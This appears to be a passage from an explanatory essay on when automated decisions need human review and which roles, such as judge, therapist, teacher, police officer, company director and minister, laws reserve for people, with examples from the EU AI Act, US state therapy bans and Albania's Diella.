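This works only if the doctor actually reviews each request. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor who receives only the requests that software declined to approve may also be too ready to reject them, because she already has a hint that something is wrong.

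The strongest objection is that a favourable decision can also do harm. Approving an unnecessary operation exposes the patient to its risks. If software wrongly awards a benefit, the recipient may have to repay it two years later. And if an agency has 100 places and 300 applicants, every approval takes a place that somebody else needed.

Software can also deprive people of something without refusing a request. England's breast screening programme used an algorithm to invite women automatically, and according to the UK Parliament report, a "coding error" left out women aged between 68 and 71. A rule against automated refusals would not have helped these women, because they had not made a request that could be refused.

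### Listed uses

The EU's AI Act lists the uses it restricts. Article 5 has banned some of them since February 2025, including certain kinds of social scoring, predicting solely from someone's profile or personality that they will commit a crime, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't make banned emotion recognition lawful by having a manager approve the results. The ban on predicting crime is narrower, since police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

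The Act allows the uses on its high-risk list but attaches duties to them. The list covers eight areas and includes judging people's creditworthiness, sorting job applicants, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and helping judges apply the law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, but the Act doesn't generally require a person to make each decision, so the list is a weaker limit than Canada's top two levels.

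Companies can tell fairly clearly from a list whether a rule applies to them, but a developer can still conclude that its own system isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A bigger weakness is that lists omit some uses. The high-risk list includes AI tools for courts but doesn't clearly cover a tool that social workers use to estimate the risk to a child. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within its eight existing areas. More capable machines make this worse, because people find new uses for a general-purpose model faster than legislators can list them.

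### Four decisions

Consider how the tests would deal with four decisions:

- A camera finds a car in a paid bay without a ticket, and the city fines the owner €40.
- A bank refuses a woman a loan of €8,000.
- A health insurer refuses an operation that a man's surgeon recommended.
- Social services remove a four-year-old from her parents because they believe the parents are neglecting her.

Taken literally, several of the rules don't apply. Canada's directive doesn't bind banks or cities, and Germany's Administrative Procedure Act doesn't govern fines. The table therefore applies the idea behind each test and ignores its legal scope.

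| Test | Parking fine | Refused loan | Refused treatment | Removal of a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | Machine, after a trial | Machine, after a trial | Machine, after a trial | Person, unless someone can devise a convincing trial |
| Discretion | Machine, if the law fixes the fine | Machine only if the bank binds itself to fixed criteria | Person | Person |
| Severity | Machine | Machine, in most cases | Person | Person |
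| Direction | Person | Person | Person | Person to remove her, machine to leave her at home |
| Listed uses | Machine | Machine, with oversight | Machine, with oversight if a public body refuses | Person if a court decides, unclear for social workers |

Only the direction test always requires a person for the parking fine, because it considers whether an outcome is unfavourable but not how unfavourable it is. A city that issues 200,000 fines a year would need about four officials to spend two minutes on each. The city could afford them, but they would spend their days confirming number plates, the kind of work in which people stop noticing mistakes. They would be more useful hearing the drivers who object.

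The discretion test is less clear about fines than the table suggests. German authorities may choose whether to pursue a minor offence, and an official might reasonably let off a driver who stopped to help an injured cyclist. In Austria, by contrast, a draft law published by Parliament provides for fully automated decisions in both general administrative procedure and administrative penalty procedure. *AVG KI in der Verwaltung*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, proposes limiting fully automated decisions with legal effect to narrow exceptions.

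The tests give different results for the loan because they treat the applicant's interests differently. The direction test assumes that she is better off with the money, but a loan she can't repay may leave her worse off than a refusal. Under the severity test, a refusal would usually count as moderate, which may be right for an applicant who wanted a holiday but far too low for one who needed to repair the van she works from. Canada's questionnaire rates a whole system in advance, so both applicants would get the same level of protection.

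The disagreement over the operation is more serious. If a good trial showed that software wrongly refused fewer operations than doctors did, the proof test would let the software decide and the severity test would not. This is the dispute about accuracy again, which no way of sorting decisions can settle. The direction test is a partial compromise, because software could approve the clear cases while a doctor remained answerable for every refusal.

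Nearly all the tests keep the removal of the child with a person, but for different reasons. A convincing trial is hardly possible because nobody learns what would have happened to a removed child at home, and no decent authority would leave children with suspected abusers at random to find out. The decision also takes discretion and has very severe effects. The direction test gives the strangest answer. If leaving the child with her parents counts as the favourable outcome, a machine could do it alone, even when she is in danger. (Moor, who reserved only basic goals and values for people, would have let a sufficiently competent machine make the whole decision.)

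### Undoing a mistake

Canada's levels refer to reversibility because a mistake matters less if somebody can undo it. A rough formula shows how. If e is the chance of a mistake, h the harm it does each week, t the number of weeks until someone corrects it, and d the damage that nobody can repair, the expected harm of a decision is

e × (h × t + d)

For a parking fine, h is small and d is close to zero, so a quick refund puts nearly everything right. For a man refused an operation on a growing tumour, d may be enormous, and a successful appeal three months later may come too late. Reversibility is therefore a good guide to when a person needs to be involved. Someone can check the fine after the driver objects, but has to check the refusal to operate before it takes effect.

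The amount of money involved is a poor guide to whether the harm from a wrong decision can be undone. The Australian government eventually repaid the money it had collected through Robodebt, but it could not undo years of distress. A refund also does little for a tenant who has already lost her flat.

Organisations can make some decisions more reversible. A welfare agency could keep paying Daniel while it investigates his €4,000, and a city could wait to collect a fine until the deadline for objections has passed. The agency would lose some money to fraud, but it could recover part of that later. Continuing payments during an investigation may protect claimants better than having a hurried official confirm each suspension.

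No such arrangement exists for the four-year-old. Returning her after six months doesn't undo the separation, and if she stays at home and her parents seriously injure her, nobody can undo that either. When both options are irreversible, reversibility gives no reason to prefer either. Irreversibility does make a mistake in either direction worse, which is a reason to spend more time on the decision if the child is safe in the meantime.

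### The harm of making people wait

But human review takes time, and a rule that people must decide everything can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for treatment a week and has four doctors who can each review 150. The queue grows by 400 a week. After ten weeks, 4,000 patients are waiting, and a new request takes nearly seven weeks to reach a doctor. Most of these patients would have got their treatment anyway, so the delay harms them without protecting them.

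If software approves 700 straightforward requests immediately, the doctors have only 300 to review and can spend twice as long on each. Some approvals will be wrong. If 2% are, 14 patients a week would get a treatment they don't need, so the insurer should also have doctors check a sample of approvals. But reviewing the harder requests and a sample of approvals is probably a much better use of the four doctors' time than confirming 700 obvious cases.

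Automation doesn't speed up decisions for everyone. During the Covid pandemic, German authorities used purely digital procedures for emergency financial aid and drew massive public criticism, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer. A person without a computer, or with a case that doesn't fit the form, may wait longer than before if the agency has also cut its staff.

Emergencies don't always require a machine to decide either. In England, police can take a child in immediate danger into protection for up to 72 hours without a court order. A person makes a quick provisional decision, and a court can then consider the case with more evidence.

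For less dangerous decisions, a legislature can make an authority's delay work in the applicant's favor. Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, some permits count as granted if the authority doesn't decide in time, normally within three months. A similar rule could give insurers days, rather than months, to decide on routine treatments. Insurers would then have a reason to hire enough doctors, and patients would not have to choose between a quick refusal by software and a long wait for a person. But the rule is safe only where a mistaken approval does little harm, so it would suit a course of physiotherapy much better than a risky operation.

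## Social roles and offices closed to machines

Joseph Weizenbaum thought people should keep computers out of some jobs even if the computers could do them. In 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. Users believed it understood them, which worried him. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes get them right. He still thought they should not be given these tasks, because they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

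Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes this passage together with a more cautious reason. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, Weizenbaum wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The bolder reason would still apply if somebody built a wise computer, while the cautious one would not, but the bolder reason is harder to defend than it was in 1976. When a language model applies a cap on damages and cites the statute as its reason, human judges accept the same basis every day, even if nobody can be sure that the stated reason produced the model's answer.

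Weizenbaum's examples suggest a better argument for his conclusion. Judges and psychiatrists hold positions in which people obey or confide in them, and those positions give them far more influence than a list of their decisions would show.

### What a role adds to its decisions

A primary-school teacher might give two detentions a week, and the school records both. She also decides whom to call on, which joke to ignore, and whether a girl who says she is fine really is. At 200 such choices a day, she makes 38,000 in a 190-day school year. Parents can challenge the detentions, but nobody reviews the other choices, because they aren't recorded and each one is trivial. These choices can still add up to real harm, as they do for a boy she passes over all year.

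Rules about single decisions can't deal with this. Each of those choices would fall into the lowest of Canada's four levels, and no pupil would receive a notice about one. The teacher's authority also continues between decisions, so children do what she says before they know why. A therapist has less authority but more trust, and a patient may tell her things he has never told his wife. Both the teacher and the therapist are also supposed to notice problems nobody has asked them to look for.

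A machine could record all 38,000 choices, which would make it easier to review than a person. A school could search the log for children the machine ignored. But a school with 30 classrooms would collect more than a million entries a year, and somebody would have to think of searching them. The log would also contain only what the machine detected, so if it missed that the girl was unhappy, no entry would show the mistake.

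Another objection is that closing a role to machines protects the people who now hold it. Professional licences keep out cheap competitors as well as bad ones, and most roles include plenty of work that a machine could do harmlessly. A good limit should therefore cover only the part of the role that needs a person, which differs from one role to another.

### Judges and arbitrators

A machine that replaced a trial judge would have to apply law to facts, but also decide which witness to believe, whether to give a struggling defendant without a lawyer more time, and when to stop a barrister from bullying someone. The arguments for allowing this are speed, consistency, and GPT-5's success on the accident case. The argument against it is that a judge can imprison people who never agreed to her authority and who can't take their case elsewhere if they distrust her.

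China has some of the most heavily computerised courts in the world, and it has also stated one of the firmest limits on AI in judging. In December 2022 its Supreme People's Court instructed lower courts that AI must not replace judges in making rulings, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference and remain responsible for the result, but the instruction doesn't prevent them from adopting whatever the software suggests.

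The preamble to the EU's AI Act likewise states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case of a judge who had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical costs. It held that such tools can't replace a judge's reasoning but let the ruling stand because the judge had reached the decision independently. In 2019 the press wrongly reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, and the country's justice ministry later denied the reports.

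Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, can change and must sign. Both sides must agree to use it, which makes it much easier to defend than an AI judge, at least between two building firms with lawyers. Consent would mean little if a phone company required AI arbitration in a contract that customers never read. French law, by contrast, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in a domestic case.

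### Therapists

A machine therapist would decide what to ask, when to reassure a patient and when to challenge him, and whether a remark about death is a figure of speech or an emergency. Some of Weizenbaum's contemporaries welcomed the prospect. The astronomer Carl Sagan was among those who hoped for cheap automated therapy, according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* closed the role of therapist to AI in August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI to schedule appointments, prepare notes and, with review, draft treatment plans, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect a client's emotions or communicate with the client therapeutically. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

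Other states have followed. Colorado's prohibition took effect on August 12, and Maine also bars AI from providing therapy (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). By November, Rhode Island, Vermont, Tennessee and Nevada had bans too (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). Utah has let the chatbots operate (Lopopolo, *U.S. states are all over the map*, 2026). California's legislature passed a bill whose sponsor wanted AI to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, 2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

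The evidence behind these laws includes a 2025 study in which researchers told several chatbots that they had just lost their job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. The chatbots simply listed bridges, according to the Daily Herald. Newer models may well handle that question better, but the example shows that a therapist has to notice when someone may be in danger, even if nobody asks about safety.

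There is also good evidence of benefit. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had designed for treatment. They gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among the users with depression had fallen by about half on average, a much larger improvement than in the waiting group. Researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when a user seemed at risk or the chatbot gave a bad answer. The trial therefore supports using a chatbot under human supervision, which isn't quite the same as giving it a therapist's job.

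The Illinois law forbids therapists to use even that arrangement, because the chatbot would be communicating therapeutically with their clients. But the law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and it defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting. It therefore probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses for comfort. The law could keep patients from using a program that researchers have tested as a treatment for depression, while still allowing them to use a chatbot that wasn't designed to treat it.

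### When the alternative is nobody

This matters most to people who can't get a therapist. Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* reports advocates' argument that chatbots can fill gaps left by a shortage of providers. In 2024 about 122 million Americans lived in areas that the federal government classed as short of mental health professionals.

Nora, a hypothetical patient with moderate depression in rural Illinois, would have to wait five months for the nearest therapist with an opening. If only humans may be therapists, she can either wait or use a general-purpose chatbot. People given the Dartmouth trial's chatbot did better than those on a waiting list, which is the comparison that matters to her.

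The usual reasons for reserving the role for humans are weak here. Her trust in the machine could be a problem if it gave her bad advice, but she may trust the general-purpose chatbot just as much. Nobody would review the machine's small judgements, but she has no one to make them for her now. If the law lets her read a self-help book while she waits, it is hard to see why it should forbid a program that has helped people like her more than waiting did.

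The better objection is about why no human therapist is available. A county that pays two therapists when it needs six has made a budget choice, and it will find that choice easier to repeat if it can report that every patient receives "therapy" within a day. In ten years there might still be two therapists, or none. The state could prevent some of this by refusing to count the machine as a provider. Nora would then keep her place in the queue, and the county would still miss its target for as long as she waited.

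The chatbot also doesn't need the rest of a therapist's role. It can help Nora plan her week and question her gloomier conclusions without writing to her employer about her fitness for work or giving evidence about her as a mother in a custody case. She would need to be able to reach a person quickly if she got worse, as people in the trial could. If the county can't provide that, the trial is much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot is safe. Offering it to someone with mild symptoms might still be reasonable, but relying on it for someone who has talked about suicide would be reckless when a crisis line or an ambulance is available and a mistake could kill her.

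### Teachers and carers

Robots in classrooms and care homes can touch people and block their way, so they would face decisions that chatbots mostly avoid. Amanda Sharkey's examples included punishing and restraining children. In England, the Education and Inspections Act 2006 lets school staff use reasonable force to stop a pupil from hurting someone, damaging property or disrupting discipline. The Act gives this power to people whom the head teacher has put in charge of pupils, so a robot that restrained a pupil would not be exercising it, and the school would have to explain which person was.

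A robot might restrain children more safely than an adult in some respects. It doesn't lose its temper, and children can be seriously hurt in the minute it takes an adult to arrive. But it first has to tell a fight from a game. Instead of restraining two boys, a robot could move between them, sound an alarm and send for a teacher, which would give it much less chance to hurt anyone if it had misread the scene.

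Reporting suspected child abuse, which the law requires of teachers in every American state, is a harder case. A machine that saw every pupil every day might notice bruises that a busy teacher missed, and fear of an angry parent wouldn't stop it from reporting them. Suppose it watches 10,000 pupils, 50 of whom are being abused. If it flags 80% of those 50 (40 children) and 2% of the other 9,950 (199 children), five out of six flags would concern families who have done nothing wrong.

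If the machine sent its warnings directly to social services, investigators would visit all 199 of those families. If the warnings went to a teacher who knew the children, she could rule out the boy who broke his arm in front of her at football practice, but she might also dismiss a true warning because most of the earlier ones were false. The 40 abused children are a strong reason to use the machine to detect possible abuse, but the report should come from someone who can be asked why she made it and who can lose her job for keeping quiet.

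American legislators have begun to regulate AI in teaching, but few have reserved the role of teacher for humans. A 2024 California law requires the instructor responsible for a community college course to be a qualified person. In May 2026 Oklahoma's governor signed a law that limits AI in public schools and requires schools to tell parents every year how they use it, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). At Alpha School, a chain of private schools in the United States, software teaches academic subjects for about two hours a day, and adults called guides motivate the children and look after them. Dividing the role this way is sensible if the guides have time to get to know the pupils, but not if a school uses the software as a reason to give each guide 60 children.

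Care homes already use machines for some restraint, though they don't call them carers. A keypad lock, for example, may stop a man with dementia from going out at midnight. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a carer who restrains someone lacking capacity must reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate. A lock can't hold that belief, so the person who decided to install it must hold it for each resident the lock confines.

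A more capable robot could do better than the lock by walking round the garden with him. That is probably what he wants, and a home with one night carer for 30 residents can't offer it. Allowing a machine to accompany him would give him more freedom. Deciding that he may no longer go out at all is different, because it settles how he lives from then on. His family should be able to argue about that decision with a person who knows him and has the power to change it.

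### Police officers

In July 2016 police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. Police chose the target and set off the charge, so the robot was a remote-controlled tool, like a rifle, and did not fill the role of a police officer. In 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots this way in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests.

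Police who operate a robot from a distance have reason to use less force. American courts judge an officer by what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, and make allowances for people who have to decide in seconds while in danger. If a man with a knife is alone in a room with a robot, only he is in danger. The robot can wait for hours, and the police can't claim that they had to shoot to save an officer. But police may also use force more readily when they face no risk themselves, and waiting is no longer safe if the man has a hostage.

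None of this requires the robot to make decisions. A robot that chose whom to shoot would face the same objection as an autonomous weapon, and it would be acting among people the police are supposed to protect. Shooting is also a very small part of police work. An officer on patrol decides whom to stop, whom to warn and whether someone who is shouting is only grieving, and most of these encounters leave no record. People who think a patrol is singling them out can at least identify an officer and complain about him. A machine could film every encounter, which would help them prove what happened, but it would also make the police much better at watching everyone else.

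The case for reserving this role for humans is therefore strongest for the power to use force. An unarmed robot that looks for a lost child or carries a telephone to a man behind a barricade does some of an officer's work without having that power.

### Company directors

A company's directors approve its accounts, choose its chief executive and decide whether to sell it. An AI director could read every document before a meeting and would have no friends on the board to protect. But shareholders can sue a human director who acts in bad faith, and courts can ban her from running companies. These remedies have no effect on software, and whoever controls the software could run the board through it without the legal duties that directors owe.

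Company law often requires human directors without mentioning AI. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Britain requires at least one. A Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board, but the law didn't recognise it as a director, and it seems to have served as an adviser whose analysis the human directors agreed to consult. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member.

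Several American states have considered explicitly banning AI from certain roles. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would forbid AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no vote. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, reports that Missouri's Senate heard a similar bill in March 2026 that would also have stopped AI from owning property. Missouri's broader AI bills died when the session ended in May, partly under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Ungovr (2026).

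The word "manager" would extend the Ohio bill far beyond company boards. A warehouse program that sets shifts and recommends dismissals does much of a manager's work, but it is unclear whether it "serves as" one. In Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the industry group TechNet complains that the bill's definition of AI might cover any rules-based software. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, answers that the bill would stop companies from blaming their "AI agent" for harm.

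Steinhauser's aim is a good one, but the bills also declare that AI is not sentient, which has little to do with that aim. A conscious machine might make a terrible director, and a company could shift blame onto a machine whether or not it had feelings. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) criticises such laws for permanently settling a scientific question. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah already have laws that deny AI legal personhood, and none of the laws and bills Rost discusses has an expiry date. He suggests that legislators should have to renew them after ten years. A ban on AI directors could avoid the problem if it were based instead on the fact that nobody can hold a machine to account.

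### Albania's minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as a minister and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had begun as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. The idea has an obvious appeal in a country with a long history of corruption, because nobody can bribe or threaten software.

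But people can bribe whoever configures the software. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for kickbacks. Nobody had been indicted, and the contracts under suspicion didn't include Diella's development. Even so, the allegations show why having a machine award contracts can prevent corruption only if the people who write its criteria and control its data are honest.

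Diella has much less legal standing than the announcement suggested. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's decree on the cabinet didn't list Diella but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". DW found no evidence that Diella had any real power to decide, and a technology specialist it interviewed called the system "just a chatbot". Nearly a year later, IntelliNews noted that the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

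Rama was still defending Diella in September 2026, when he described it at the United Nations as a way to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) covers a video message from November in which the "virtual minister" presented a new model of centralised procurement.

Parliament can summon a human minister, catch her in a contradiction and force her out, and this is much of what distinguishes a minister from a senior official. Members of parliament can't question a video, but under the decree they can direct their questions to Rama. That is better than having nobody to ask, but a prime minister who answers for everything will probably know less about a disputed tender than a procurement minister would.

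### Holding the title and doing the work

Diella has the title of minister, but no one has shown that it does any of a minister's work. A "wellness companion" that treats depression does a therapist's work without the title. Laws that close a role to machines may therefore forbid either the title or the work, with very different effects.

Tennessee's 2026 law bars AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, with a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health*. This bans the title, so a company could apparently comply by removing the word "therapist" without changing the conversations. Ruder nevertheless groups Tennessee with Illinois, which forbids AI from doing the work itself. Nevada's law does some of both. It stops companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental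 health care, as the Association of Health Care Journalists (2025) describes, and also covers systems specifically programmed to provide it. California's title ban took effect in January 2026 and makes it illegal for an AI product to imply that a licensed health professional is providing its care. After Newsom's veto, the state still has no general ban on AI doing the work.

Patients lose almost nothing when chatbots are banned from calling themselves doctors. They can still get the same help, and they are less likely to mistake a chatbot for someone with training, insurance and a licence that can be revoked. But the ban doesn't protect them from bad treatment by a chatbot that is honestly labelled.

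Bans on the work can protect her from that, but they also deny her any good treatment the machine would have given. How much is lost depends on how well the machines perform and how many therapists are available, and both can change within a few years. Rost's proposal of an expiry date therefore suits these bans especially well. Illinois could require its legislators to review the latest trials and the waiting lists before renewing the ban. A title ban doesn't need an expiry date, because a chatbot would still have no licence however well it did in trials.
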